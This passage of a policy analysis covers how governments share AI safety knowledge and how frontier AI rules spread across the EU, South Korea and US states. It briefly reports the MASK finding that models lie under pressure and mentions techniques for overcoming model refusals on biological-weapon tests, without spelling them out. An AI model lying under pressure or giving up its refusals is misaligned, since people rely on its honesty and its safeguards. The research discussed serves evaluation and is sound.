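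Sometimes the result depended on which measure of a property was used. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, 70 per cent of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence are right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5 per cent correlation with the language models' accuracy because it also rewards correct answers. A measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 20.1 per cent.

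These correlations can help governments judge which training methods to share, although they don't directly show which knowledge is dangerous to share. More capable models tend to do better on TruthfulQA, but downloading the benchmark doesn't make a model more capable. A new training method that raises a model's TruthfulQA score, however, may do so by making the model better at everything, and a government worried about rivals would want to check for that before sharing the method. A method that helps a model resist jailbreaks and changes little else is easier to share.

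Methods for removing weapons knowledge from a model may be safer to share than the questions that test whether the removal worked. The WMDP correlation is negative because more capable models contain more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Removing that knowledge takes away an ability that a rival might want, so sharing the technique carries little risk of strengthening the rival's models.

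The models in the 2024 analysis, such as Llama 2 and Mixtral, are now very old, but later studies also found that some safety properties do not simply improve with capability. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measured honesty separately from accuracy. The researchers asked each model neutral questions to establish what it believed, then pressured it to say something else. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training had a rank correlation of 87.3 per cent with accuracy but −59.9 per cent with honesty. *PropensityBench* (2025) reported a correlation of only about 10 per cent between general capability and a measure of how far models avoid dangerous behaviour.

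In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) give a reason to be careful with all such figures. One benchmark they examined, R-Judge, tests whether a model can tell if an AI agent's recorded actions were unsafe. Its correlation with a general knowledge test was 0.71 when they gave equal weight to recognising safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 when they counted just the safe records that a model recognised as safe. That second correlation had been 0.85 in their first nine models, before they expanded the group to 20. A government shouldn't decide what to share on the basis of one metric and a handful of models.

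### Three tiers for government institutes

Governments also have to decide what to share with friendly countries. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs?* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes rules for what AI safety institutes (AISIs), the government bodies that test advanced models, should share. Britain and the United States have leading AI companies, so they have more to share and more to lose than most other members of the Network.

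Thurnherr proposes that an institute ask two questions about any information that might be useful to others. The first is whether it includes sensitive or proprietary material, and the second is whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or increase risks to national security. If both answers are no, the institute should normally share the information. If either is yes, the institute should not share it with the whole Network for now, though it might tell a trusted ally. If neither is yes but at least one is unclear, the institute should decide case by case.

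The first tier, "No Brainers", covers information that institutes should share by default. It includes lessons on running and expanding an institute, standards for evaluations and risk management, definitions of AI incidents, and software such as Inspect, the British institute's testing platform. Bucknall and colleagues rate infrastructure as riskier, but their category also includes shared computing clusters, and they agree that testing platforms like Inspect probably don't reveal national secrets.

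The "Gray Area" includes unfinished research, forecasts of what future models will be able to do, and detailed evaluation methods. Sharing early research can save other institutes from repeating it, but the research may turn out to help improve capabilities. A forecast that future models will help with a particular kind of attack can prepare other governments for it, but can also give criminals a reason to steal such a model. Test results for models already on the market are also in this category, since a very detailed report could still damage the institute's relationship with the developer.

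"High Trust" information includes model weights, other trade secrets, access to unreleased models, and those models' test results. It also includes detailed reports of cyberattacks on AI companies, which could help thieves find weaknesses. Thurnherr worries that companies will stop cooperating if an institute passes on their secrets, especially where no law requires them to provide information. An institute with stronger legal powers would have less reason to worry.

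The tiers are most useful at the two ends. Much of what other institutes most want, such as detailed methods and recent results, falls in the Gray Area, where the decision to share depends on each country's priorities. Thurnherr acknowledges that the categories need to be finer. She also points out that sharing can go too far even when nothing leaks, because institutes that all adopt the same methods may all miss the same problem.

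These rules are for sharing within a network that does not include China. A government would probably be more cautious with a rival, so some of the Gray Area would move into the top tier.

### A test for dangerous biological knowledge

Suppose an institute has developed a test of whether an AI model knows enough to help someone make a biological weapon. Disclosing the test's existence, its design, its questions and its results would each raise different problems.

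The institute can safely disclose that the test exists. Developers and governments have discussed this danger publicly for years, so the announcement reveals no secret and makes no model more capable. It may also prompt a country without such a test to ask for help or develop its own.

The institute can easily explain whether the design uses multiple-choice questions or compares people using the model with people working without it, how many attempts it allows, and what result would cause concern. These are evaluation standards, which are in Thurnherr's first tier. The exact techniques for drawing out a model's full knowledge or overcoming its refusals are harder to share. They are in the Gray Area, and if they leaked, they could help someone get dangerous answers from other models too.

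The test questions are more sensitive. A realistic question may reveal which step in making a pathogen is difficult, and the marking guide may explain how to get past it. Bucknall and colleagues consider the leak of specialist knowledge a moderate risk in this field. Releasing the questions widely would also make the test less informative, as happens with any published benchmark.

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) avoids some of this danger because its published questions cover related knowledge and exclude sensitive material. As a result, the score is less direct evidence of whether a model could help with an actual attack. Rival institutes could instead agree on a design and each write their own questions. They would keep their specialist knowledge to themselves, but their scores would be harder to compare.

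Whether rivals can share test results depends on the timing and the level of detail. Before a model's release, results are High Trust, partly because they may reveal more than the model's knowledge of biology. In the 2024 analysis, WMDP biosecurity scores ranked models in almost exactly the reverse order of their general capability. If that still holds, a rival that sees an unreleased model's score also gets a good idea of how advanced the model is. A developer could weaken this link by removing the dangerous knowledge from its model.

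After release, a rival can usually test the model for itself, so the institute has less to hide. The institute can also report only that a model exceeded an agreed threshold, which warns other governments without revealing to a would-be attacker which subjects the model is strongest in. But a score alone can mislead. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that the same ability lets a model teach chemistry and help cause harm, so the risk also depends on who uses the model and in what setting. Other governments therefore need to know what safeguards the model had when the institute tested it.

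### Delay, vetted access and intermediaries

Blomquist and colleagues suggest selective disclosure and trusted intermediaries as ways to share safety advances without harming security, but do not work out either in detail. Selective disclosure means publishing some knowledge and withholding the rest. The MASK benchmark does this for a different reason. Its creators published 1,000 examples and withheld another 500 to detect whether developers have tuned their models to the public ones. Outsiders can study the method and run most of the test, but they can't check the withheld examples.

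**Delayed release.** If an institute waits until a model is on the market to share its results, everyone eventually gets them, but foreign regulators learn of a danger only after people in their countries can use the model. Delay works best when the information becomes less dangerous with time. Security researchers often give a software company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, because the flaw matters much less once users have the fix. An AI company can similarly block a jailbreak before it is published if the model runs on the company's own servers, but it cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded. Delay is a poor way to share the most dangerous test questions, because instructions for making a pathogen are still dangerous after 90 days.

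**Vetted access.** An institute can share sensitive material immediately with people or organisations it has checked. The more of them there are, the more likely it is that one will leak. If each of n recipients has an independent probability q of leaking the material in a year, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each recipient carries a 2 per cent risk of a leak, the chance of at least one leak is about 6 per cent with three recipients, 18 per cent with ten and 45 per cent with thirty. This gives the institute a reason to keep the group small, which turns the knowledge into a club good. Rivals will usually be left out, and friendly countries may be too if they lack secure facilities or staff with security clearance, even if they will use the same AI systems as everyone else.

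A trusted, independent body could hold the test questions, test the model and tell other countries, including rivals, only whether it passed. The questions and the model's weights would stay secret. But the other countries would not learn how to test the next model, and they would have to trust the body's competence as well as its honesty. The body would also attract spies, since it would have access to secrets from several countries.

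The United States and China might struggle to find an intermediary that both trust. They could instead use a secure enclave, a protected computing environment in which a test can run without exposing its questions. Bucknall and colleagues report early demonstrations of this idea. An American institute could test a Chinese model this way, and a Chinese institute could test an American one. Each side would still need proof that the other had supplied the model it actually uses rather than a safer one prepared for the test. Research on verifiable audits, an area that Bucknall and colleagues consider suitable for cooperation, could help provide that proof.

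## How regulatory lessons move between countries

Sharing regulatory knowledge raises fewer security worries than sharing test questions or model weights. Once a government publishes a law, others can borrow from it freely. But a country that copies an AI rule before anyone knows its effects cannot learn from how the rule worked elsewhere.

### Learning, emulation, competition and coercion

Policy diffusion occurs when one government's policy choice changes the choices of others. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) distinguish four routes by which this happens in their introduction to a symposium on the spread of free markets and democracy.

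| Route | Why a government follows another | Pattern that points to this route |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | It believes the policy worked elsewhere | Adoption rises after measurable success abroad |
| Emulation | It wants to resemble a country it admires or to meet an accepted norm | It follows countries with a similar culture, or the advice of expert networks, whatever the results |
| Competition | It fears losing trade or investment | It follows the countries it competes with |
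| Coercion | A stronger government or organisation rewards or punishes it | The stronger party favours the policy, and the countries most dependent on it adopt the policy |

Of the reasons governments copy each other's rules, only learning depends on evidence of what worked. If a government copies a rule to look modern or to win a trade deal, the rule may still be good, but nobody else can treat the government's decision as evidence of that.

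Researchers first have to show that governments influenced each other, since two countries with the same problem may independently choose the same answer. Then they look for the patterns in the table. In one of the symposium's studies, Elkins, Guzman and Simmons found that developing countries were much more likely to sign investment treaties when their main competitors had done so. Countries that borrowed from the International Monetary Fund also signed more often, possibly under pressure. The study found some sign of learning, because more countries signed in years when the treaties were most strongly associated with foreign investment. A shared region, language or colonial history made no difference, which counts against emulation.

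*The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008) separates the same four routes in the spread of smoking restrictions across the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000. In its terms, a city learns when it looks at the policy, and imitates (the paper's word for emulation) when it looks at the government that adopted it. A child who stays away from a stove after seeing someone burned has learned, while one who jumps off a garage roof because an older brother did is imitating. The study found evidence for all four routes, but the effect of imitation faded fastest. Larger cities were better at learning and less likely to imitate.

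Shipan and Volden could not measure how well the restrictions had worked in each city, so they used a policy's spread across a state as a sign that cities had an opportunity to learn about it. They considered this reasonable because cities rarely repealed the restrictions and health research had found them effective. Neither reason applies yet to AI safety laws, which are too new for a lack of repeals to mean much. The number of countries with such laws is therefore poor evidence that governments are learning from each other.

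Even a government that wants to learn can be misled by that count. Simmons and colleagues describe learning as Bayesian updating, in which a government revises its beliefs as evidence arrives. Suppose it thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that an audit rule works. A working rule gets a favourable evaluation 80 per cent of the time, and a useless one gets it 30 per cent of the time. After one favourable evaluation, the chance that the rule works is

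(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 73%

A second, independent evaluation with the same result would raise the figure from 73 to about 88 per cent. If a second country merely copies the first without evaluating anything, the figure should stay at 73 per cent, so ten adoptions may provide no more evidence than one.

Governments can also be selective about the evidence. Lee and Strang's study in the same symposium looked at rich countries that cut public employment in the 1980s and 1990s. These governments responded strongly to signs that cuts had helped an economy and heavily discounted signs that a larger public sector had. They learned from each other, but accepted only the lessons that the economic thinking of the time had led them to expect.

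### The Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's ability to set rules beyond its borders without anyone else's agreement. EU rules can spread in two ways, neither of which requires evidence that the rules work. Companies may apply them to everything they sell because making one product is cheaper than making two. Foreign governments may also pass similar laws, sometimes at the urging of local companies that already follow the EU's rules and want their competitors to do the same.

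Whether AI companies follow an EU rule worldwide depends on what the rule covers. Training a frontier model twice would be very expensive, so EU rules about testing a model before release probably affect the version that everyone uses. Companies can more easily confine their response to Europe when a rule covers a particular use, such as screening job applicants. They can also withhold products from Europe, as Meta did in 2024 with some of its models, which it blamed on unpredictable regulation.

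Companies can sometimes avoid a European rule and still keep their European users. In *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold give the example of Google Books. Google scanned the books in the United States, where fair use protected it, and offered the service to Europeans without incurring European copyright liability for the scanning. An AI developer might choose where to train its models for the same reason. The EU could respond by extending its rules to conduct abroad, but Lancieri and colleagues argue that other governments have too much at stake in AI to let foreign rules dominate. They expect fragmentation with occasional bursts of cooperation and think the EU will fail to impose its AI rules on the world.

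South Korea looks like the best evidence for the government version. Its AI Basic Act came into force in January 2026, before most of the EU's AI Act did. In an essay for the Institute for Ethics in AI at the Technical University of Munich, Bahr writes that South Korea "emulated" the EU's approach to risk and transparency. Both laws put extra duties on AI used for important decisions, such as those about people's health or jobs, and both require companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI.

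South Korea's law may have borrowed its categories from the EU's, but it has no equivalent of the EU's list of banned uses and puts much more emphasis on promoting the industry. Its maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, while the EU's is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Bahr also counts Brazil, Canada and California among the places that drew on the AI Act, but the main evidence is that their measures resemble it. The Canadian bill died in January 2025 when Parliament's session ended. The essay's source for its claim about Korea is an article titled *Burying the Brussels Effect? AI Act Inspires Few Copycats*.

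South Korea could not have learned from the AI Act's results, because its National Assembly passed the Basic Act in December 2024, before any of the EU's duties had taken effect. The EU's duties on high-risk systems were due to take effect in August 2026, but a law that came into force that July postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). South Korea will therefore have almost two years' experience with comparable duties before the EU has any, though a grace period on fines will limit what it can learn about enforcement.

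The delay weakens the Brussels effect for high-risk systems. Companies now have less reason to redesign their products, and foreign governments have no working example to copy. The delay does not affect the EU's separate duties for general-purpose models, which began in August 2025. The EU delayed partly because the technical standards that companies needed to comply were not ready. Any country that borrowed the EU's high-risk categories can check whether it has the same problem.

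### Six versions of the safety-framework duty

The requirement that frontier developers publish a safety framework, like the one Anthropic issued in 2023, has spread further and faster than most AI rules. The table shows how the requirement changed from one version to the next and how much experience with it each version could have drawn on.

| Version | Legal status | Main change | Experience available |
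|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Voluntary | A common deadline and a promise to stop above stated risk thresholds | Eight months since the first company framework |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | The regulator sees the full framework | Five months since the Seoul deadline |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | Law | Publication becomes compulsory, with fines | Seven months since the Seoul deadline |
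| New York's RAISE Act, December 2025 | Law | A new state office and faster incident reports | SB 53 not yet in force |
| US federal draft, mid-2026 | Not enacted | Licensed auditors judge whether safeguards are adequate | SB 53 in force for about five months |
| Illinois's SB 315, July 2026 | Law | Yearly independent audits | SB 53 in force for six months, RAISE not yet |

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), in the AGORA database of AI policies, lists the 16 companies that made the commitments, including American developers, China's Zhipu, France's Mistral and others from South Korea, Canada and the United Arab Emirates. They agreed to publish a framework on severe risks by the next summit, which France held in February 2025. According to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, they also agreed to define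 thresholds for intolerable risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. The companies chose the thresholds themselves, and nobody could penalise them for missing the deadline.

The EU's code of practice gives developers of the most capable general-purpose models a way to show that they comply with the AI Act, which requires them to assess and reduce systemic risks. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter must write a framework, keep it up to date and give the full text to the EU's AI Office. It must also decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable and proceed only if a model meets that standard, which largely preserves the Seoul promise. But the public may see less than under the Seoul commitments, because developers have to publish only a summary, and only where this helps to assess or reduce the risks.

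In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, and asked a group of experts for advice. Their report emphasised transparency, and Senator Scott Wiener then amended a less strict bill, SB 53, to include its findings, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. This is the clearest use of evidence in the sequence, but the report drew many of its lessons from other industries, such as tobacco and energy, and could not establish whether publishing frameworks had made AI safer.

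SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but they may rewrite the framework if they publish the new version with a justification. California therefore made publication compulsory but did not adopt the Seoul promise to stop above a risk threshold. In February 2026, SB 53 did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its own promise to pause.

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, was stricter than California's SB 53. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53, and the rewritten law dropped the ban. SB 53 did not take effect until 1 January 2026, so New York could not have based that choice on the California law's results.

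**Illinois's SB 315.** Illinois borrowed many core duties from both states, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies a yearly independent third-party audit as the main addition. Without an audit, outsiders mostly have to take a company's word that it follows its own framework. Lawmakers had good reason to require one, but they could have seen this weakness by reading the earlier laws, without data on how companies had behaved under them.

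Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act shortly before Illinois's governor signed SB 315. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that the draft's transparency duties resemble those of California and New York, but its audits go further than Illinois's. An auditor in Illinois checks whether a company follows its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. Under the draft, federally licensed auditors would also judge whether the company's measures were adequate and recommend changes. The draft did not require companies to accept the recommendations, but an aide to Trahan said the final bill would.

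Lawmakers don't seem to have based any of these versions on measured results from the one before. The dates rule this out for New York and make it unlikely for the rest. Lawmakers did learn about politics. After one veto, California's legislature found a version the governor would sign, and New York and Illinois could see that such a law was possible. Shipan and Volden count this as learning too, but a foreign regulator can't learn from it whether the duty prevents harm.

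Other routes probably mattered more. Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Expert and campaign groups can also carry a policy from place to place, and an analysis by the California Legislature lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the bill's sponsors. States also had an economic reason to use similar wording, because it makes compliance cheaper for companies that operate in all of them.

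### What studies of convergence measure

The American state laws are an unusually clear case of borrowing because lawmakers openly reused earlier texts. Most cross-country studies of AI policy measure similarity, which is weaker evidence of borrowing. Gilardi (2016) explains that convergence, the degree to which policies become more alike, is an outcome that may or may not have been caused by diffusion, the process by which one government's policies influence another's.

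*Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025), a University of Cambridge study, analysed 327 policy documents and press releases on AI from 2015 to 2024. Of these, 72 came from the Asia-Pacific forum APEC, 85 from the Southeast Asian association ASEAN, 99 from the African Union and 71 from the G20. A language model labelled the themes in each document, and the researchers then checked the quotations, developed the themes by hand and mapped the connections between them. All four organisations prioritised the same ten themes, including education, work, gender equality and climate policy.

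Turobov and colleagues argue that the organisations show "functional equivalence", meaning that they use different tools to achieve similar results. To reduce bias in AI, for example, APEC favours supervised trials, ASEAN wants safeguards at deployment and the G20 calls for more varied training data. But documents show what an organisation intends, so establishing that these tools achieve the same results would require measuring bias in systems subject to each of them.

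The study also uses the term "equivalent" too broadly. It treats the African Union's emphasis on national control of data and APEC's support for moving data across borders as equivalent because each suits the organisation's members. By that standard, almost any two sensible policies would be equivalent, even if a company could not comply with both.

None of the ten shared themes is specifically about safety. "AI risks" is among the 15 most frequent themes for the African Union and the G20, with 19 and 14 mentions, but not for APEC or ASEAN. The study supports the view that many governments have similar ambitions for AI, but offers less evidence that they agree on how to make it safe.

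A few documents record policy borrowing. The G20 said in 2019 that it had drawn its AI principles from the OECD's, and according to a 2024 APEC article, South Korea and others helped Peru develop its AI strategies. Researchers could study such cases further, for example by asking what Peru adopted, what it rejected and why.

*Global cooperation on AI governance under way* (Singh, 2026) describes a similar analysis of national AI strategies, which more than 70 countries have published since 2016. Singh's team used topic modelling, which groups documents by the words they tend to share. EU countries clustered together, as did Latin American ones, and Spain appeared in both groups. The United States and China each stood apart from all other countries. Singh takes the clusters as signs that governments are learning from each other. They could equally reflect emulation, or neighbours with similar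 economies reaching similar conclusions independently.

A stronger test would be to record when governments published evaluations of an AI rule, then check whether favourable ones made other countries more likely to adopt it and unfavourable ones made them abandon it. There are too few evaluations to do this yet.

### Why lessons travel badly

There are few evaluations partly because the laws are new, but time alone won't fix this. The harms that frontier AI laws aim to prevent are rare, so a year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that a law helped. Regulators can more easily measure intermediate results, such as whether companies finish their tests before release or correct the problems auditors find. They would have to start collecting this information early, because it is hard to reconstruct afterwards.

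Regulators also learn much of what they know by doing the job, and would struggle to write it down. An official who has read twenty safety frameworks may recognise when a company has defined a threshold so loosely that no model will ever cross it. Another country can quickly copy the duty to publish a framework without gaining that judgement. Staff exchanges may pass on more of this knowledge than documents do.

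Legal systems differ as well. The EU modelled its rules for high-risk AI on its product-safety law, which already had technical standards and bodies authorised to certify products. A country without these would have to build them or find a substitute. In the United States, a company can challenge a duty to disclose information as a violation of its freedom of speech. AI rules are often complex and incompatible with current practice, two traits that New Books Network's *Why Bad Policies Spread (and Good Ones Don't)*, a summary of a 2021 book by Shipan and Volden, gives as reasons good policies may not spread.

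Some governments also lack the staff and money to use what they borrow. Simmons and colleagues recount a study by Strang and Chang of international labour treaties that guaranteed welfare rights. Many countries ratified the treaties, but welfare spending rose only in the developed ones. Poorer governments may have been sincere but lacked the money. An AI law could likewise have little effect in a country where no official has time to read the frameworks the law requires. Smaller American cities were also worse at learning from others' smoking rules. The governments that would save the most by using others' experience may therefore be the least able to use it.

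### Fast copying or more experiment

When a policy spreads quickly, its mistakes spread too. *Why Bad Policies Spread (and Good Ones Don't)* (Shipan and Volden, 2021) argues that good policies win out when policymakers can observe experiments, have time to learn from them, and have the right incentives and expertise. It compares two responses to COVID-19 in the United States. Stay-at-home orders spread from one state to a large majority in a little over two weeks in 2020, before anyone could assess how well they worked. Mask mandates took until August to reach most states, as evidence accumulated from the states that had tried them.

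Waiting made states' decisions on masks better informed, but it also led to more infections. Shipan and Volden cite an estimate that mandates in 15 states had prevented between 230,000 and 450,000 cases by mid-May, when most states had no mandate. Whether a government should wait depends on how much harm the delay may cause, how much it will learn in the meantime and how easily it can reverse a mistake.

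A duty to publish a safety framework does well on this test because it costs a large developer little and a legislature can easily amend it. A fixed technical threshold is riskier to copy. In 2023 the Biden administration required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but California legislators had already put the figure in SB 1047 and later included it in SB 53, and New York and South Korea adopted it too. Nobody had shown that models become dangerous at that threshold. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, each of these governments will have the same gap in its rules.

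Lancieri and colleagues point out that when rules differ, companies must spend time and money just to understand several overlapping laws, which may conflict. If governments instead avoid overlap, companies can move to wherever the rules are weakest, and governments may weaken their rules to attract them. American lawyers disagree about how fragmented the state laws are. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork", while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes three "substantially harmonized" laws that amount to a national standard. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026), so few large developers could avoid all of them.

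Differences between frontier safety laws probably do only modest harm, because the heaviest duties in SB 53 apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which can afford lawyers. Differing laws would do more harm if they covered thousands of small companies that use AI in hiring or health care.

States can learn less from experimenting with frontier AI laws than cities could from experimenting with smoking bans. Researchers could compare restaurants in a city that had banned smoking with restaurants in one that had not. But the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois all apply to the same few companies. A company that improves its security to pass an audit in Illinois improves it for everyone, so states can't serve as comparison groups for one another. They can still learn by imposing different duties and seeing how companies respond, or by comparing developers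 just above a law's size threshold with those just below it.

A single national rule would make even this kind of learning harder. The federal draft would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Political scientists call this kind of restriction coercion, and some American states used it to stop their cities from passing stricter smoking laws. Illinois's audit requirement begins in January 2028, so if Congress passed the draft before then, the state might never see the results of its first audit. Federal audits could replace the Illinois audits and might well be better, but no state could try a different kind.

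## Networks of regulators and testing institutes

Officials share the lessons that published laws leave out by holding meetings, lending each other staff, supervising trials and testing AI models together. These exchanges take time and money, and many work only if someone admits what went wrong.

### Meetings, databases and borrowed staff

In May 2025 UNESCO invited AI supervisors, policymakers and researchers to Paris to compare experiences. The meeting was part of an EU-funded project that UNESCO runs with the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure to help authorities supervise AI under the AI Act and similar laws. UNESCO's *Pathways on Capacity Building for AI Supervisory Authorities* (2025) collects papers by participants. It also mentions a Global Network of AI Supervisory Authorities, which UNESCO designed to continue such exchanges.

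Officials leave network meetings with contacts they can call when they face a difficult case. They may also hear about mistakes that nobody would describe in a public report. But that knowledge stays with the people who attended, and an authority loses it when those people change jobs. UNESCO says peer networks have helped authorities prepare faster. This is plausible, but researchers would have to compare authorities that joined a network with similar ones that did not to measure the effect.

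In one of the UNESCO papers, Kevin Zandermann of the Tony Blair Institute proposes that authorities keep "evidence libraries" of precedents, failures and corrective actions to avoid losing institutional memory. A new authority could start with a small set of cases. An entry might record what the regulator asked a company for, what it received and what it would ask for next time. Foreign regulators could use these entries directly if confidentiality rules allowed them access.

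The OECD's public database of AI policies lists more than a thousand initiatives from about 70 countries and the EU, so an official drafting an audit rule can quickly find out who else has one. But governments supply much of the information themselves and have little reason to report that a programme failed, so the database is less useful for judging policies than for finding them.

Staff exchanges can pass on judgement that databases do not record. When Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to work together on AI testing, they said they would explore such exchanges. Most secondments in AI policy, however, move people between government and industry. *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief by von Knebel for Mila, describes the danger that regulators will come to favour the companies they deal with. Some evidence shows that commissioners who later take industry jobs become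 friendlier to industry in their final year in office. Other studies find that companies prefer to hire tougher-than-average regulators, which would give officials a reason to be competent and strict.

A secondment from one regulator to another mostly avoids this conflict of interest, but it has other drawbacks. An authority with ten AI specialists that lends one abroad for six months loses 5 per cent of its specialist time that year. It benefits only if the specialist returns and teaches colleagues, and a specialist from a poorer authority may stay for the host's higher salary. The visitor may also be unable to see the most instructive files, because companies gave them to the host in confidence.

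Regulators that share a pool of experts can split the cost. The Alan Turing Institute's *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI*, a study for the British government based on interviews with regulators, found that many were at an early stage of preparing for AI and that all faced similar obstacles. They lacked skills and money, had trouble recruiting, and did not coordinate enough. Existing forums covered only some regulators and had no secure funding.

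The study proposed a voluntary common hub that would train staff, map risks and gaps in regulation, build shared AI tools and lend out expertise. An independent and respected centre of AI research would host it. That description fits the Alan Turing Institute itself, which gives it an interest in promoting the idea, but the economic reasoning is sound. Ten small regulators that each need a specialist for five weeks a year can share one person, even though none could justify hiring one alone.

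A hub of experts shared by several countries would be harder to run than a British one. British regulators answer to the same parliament and work under related laws, while an expert advising regulators in both Nairobi and Seoul would have to learn two legal systems and two sets of secrecy rules. After a serious incident, all the members would also want the experts' help at once. The hub would probably be most useful for technical questions that don't depend much on local law, such as whether a company's test supports its claims.

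### What a sandbox can teach

A regulatory sandbox lets officials watch a product in use before they settle the rules for it. Suppose a law requires a doctor to see every patient in person, and a company wants to use AI for diagnosis. The regulator admits the company to a trial, relaxes the requirement for a few hundred patients, and decides in advance which errors would end the trial. After the company reports the results, the regulator can keep, change or drop the requirement, and publish its reasons so that other countries don't have to repeat the trial.

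Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened one of the first sandboxes, for financial technology, in 2016, and a later survey counted 199 sandboxes in 92 countries. Governments usually judge them by whether they promote innovation. Early research on the British sandbox found a rise in funding similar to the one Abiri cites, but Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan reanalysed the data in 2024 and found no statistically significant effect overall. There is less research on what regulators learn. An ethnographic study of a British trial of AI in medical diagnosis found that the trial helped officials explore gaps in their knowledge, though some were uncomfortable as learners.

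Brazil, Colombia, Mauritius, Mexico, Rwanda and Thailand have planned or started AI sandboxes without first passing a comprehensive AI law. Learning is central in their official documents, and the countries expect companies to learn too, since some developers don't know which existing laws apply to them. The countries differ in how they make room for experiments. Brazil and Colombia rely on flexible interpretation of existing law. Thailand and Mauritius ask participants which approach would suit them, and Mexico and Rwanda expect the government to create a special space with its own guidelines.

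Colombia is the clearest example of a sandbox that led to a rule. Its data protection authority used the sandbox to explore how developers could build privacy into AI systems from the start. This helped it issue the country's first official guidelines on data protection and AI in 2024, which call for better anonymisation and detailed records of how developers design a system.

The lessons are less accessible to other countries. Nearly all of the six sandboxes planned a final report or something similar, but no finished one has been found. Some sandboxes had barely started, and officials may have lacked the time to write. Trade secrets are another obstacle, as Brazil's authority acknowledges, because a company may withhold the details that explain a result. A regulator can promise confidentiality to get those details, but then it can't publish them.

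None of the six compares alternative rules, either. A regulator that runs a successful trial with one company under one set of conditions learns that those conditions were workable, but not whether weaker ones would have been just as safe. Von Knebel adds that a sandbox can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, may favour the companies it admits, and can leave a regulator more dependent on industry if the sandbox replaces in-house expertise.

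A cross-border sandbox could provide the missing comparison between safeguards. Two countries could test the same diagnostic tool, with one requiring a doctor to check every result and the other requiring checks only when the tool reports low confidence. The comparison would be imperfect because patients and hospitals differ between countries, but both regulators would still learn more than they would from two unrelated trials.

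Financial regulators have already tried cross-border testing through the Global Financial Innovation Network, which grew out of a British proposal for a "global sandbox". The network began work in 2019 and invited firms to test products in several countries at once. It received 44 applications for its pilot and selected eight firms, but none of them produced a test plan that satisfied every regulator involved. Each country had its own entry conditions and could relax only its own rules.

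In an AI version, regulators could avoid some of this trouble by agreeing on a single application form, test plan and reporting format while each still decides what to permit. Regulators that can't relax any rules could still observe. Cooperation can also be simpler, as with Mexico's sandbox, where Britain paid for a project that shared experience and helped design the trial.

Sandboxes suit products such as diagnostic tools and hiring software, whose errors show up within months. Regulators can't learn much from them about whether a frontier model will cause a rare catastrophe. To assess that risk, governments have relied more on testing the models themselves.

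### A network for testing models

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each takes part through a government institute or office that tests AI or works on its safety. Before the meeting, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) urged the members to seek agreement on standards, especially for the safety frameworks that companies had promised to publish.

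The members have concentrated on how to test models instead. In December 2025 they renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety", and Britain became its coordinator. *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, a release from Britain's technology ministry (DSIT), says the change reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

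The Network has published three joint exercises.

| | Pilot, November 2024 | Languages, 2025 | Agents, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | United States, UK, Singapore | Singapore, with Japan and the UK | Singapore for leaks and fraud, UK for cybersecurity |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | One large closed model and one smaller open one, for leaks and fraud |
| Languages | Several, including Swahili and Yoruba | Ten | Nine, for leaks and fraud |
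| Tasks | Public tests of maths, reading and multilingual knowledge | Up to 699 prompts per language | 158 tasks on leaks and fraud, plus cybersecurity tests |

In a pilot, three institutes tested an open model from Meta on three public benchmarks. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes called this a proof of concept, meant to explore problems of method rather than to discover anything new about safety. Two institutes can get surprisingly different scores for the same model because they word the instructions differently, or because one uses a cloud provider that runs a compressed version of the model.

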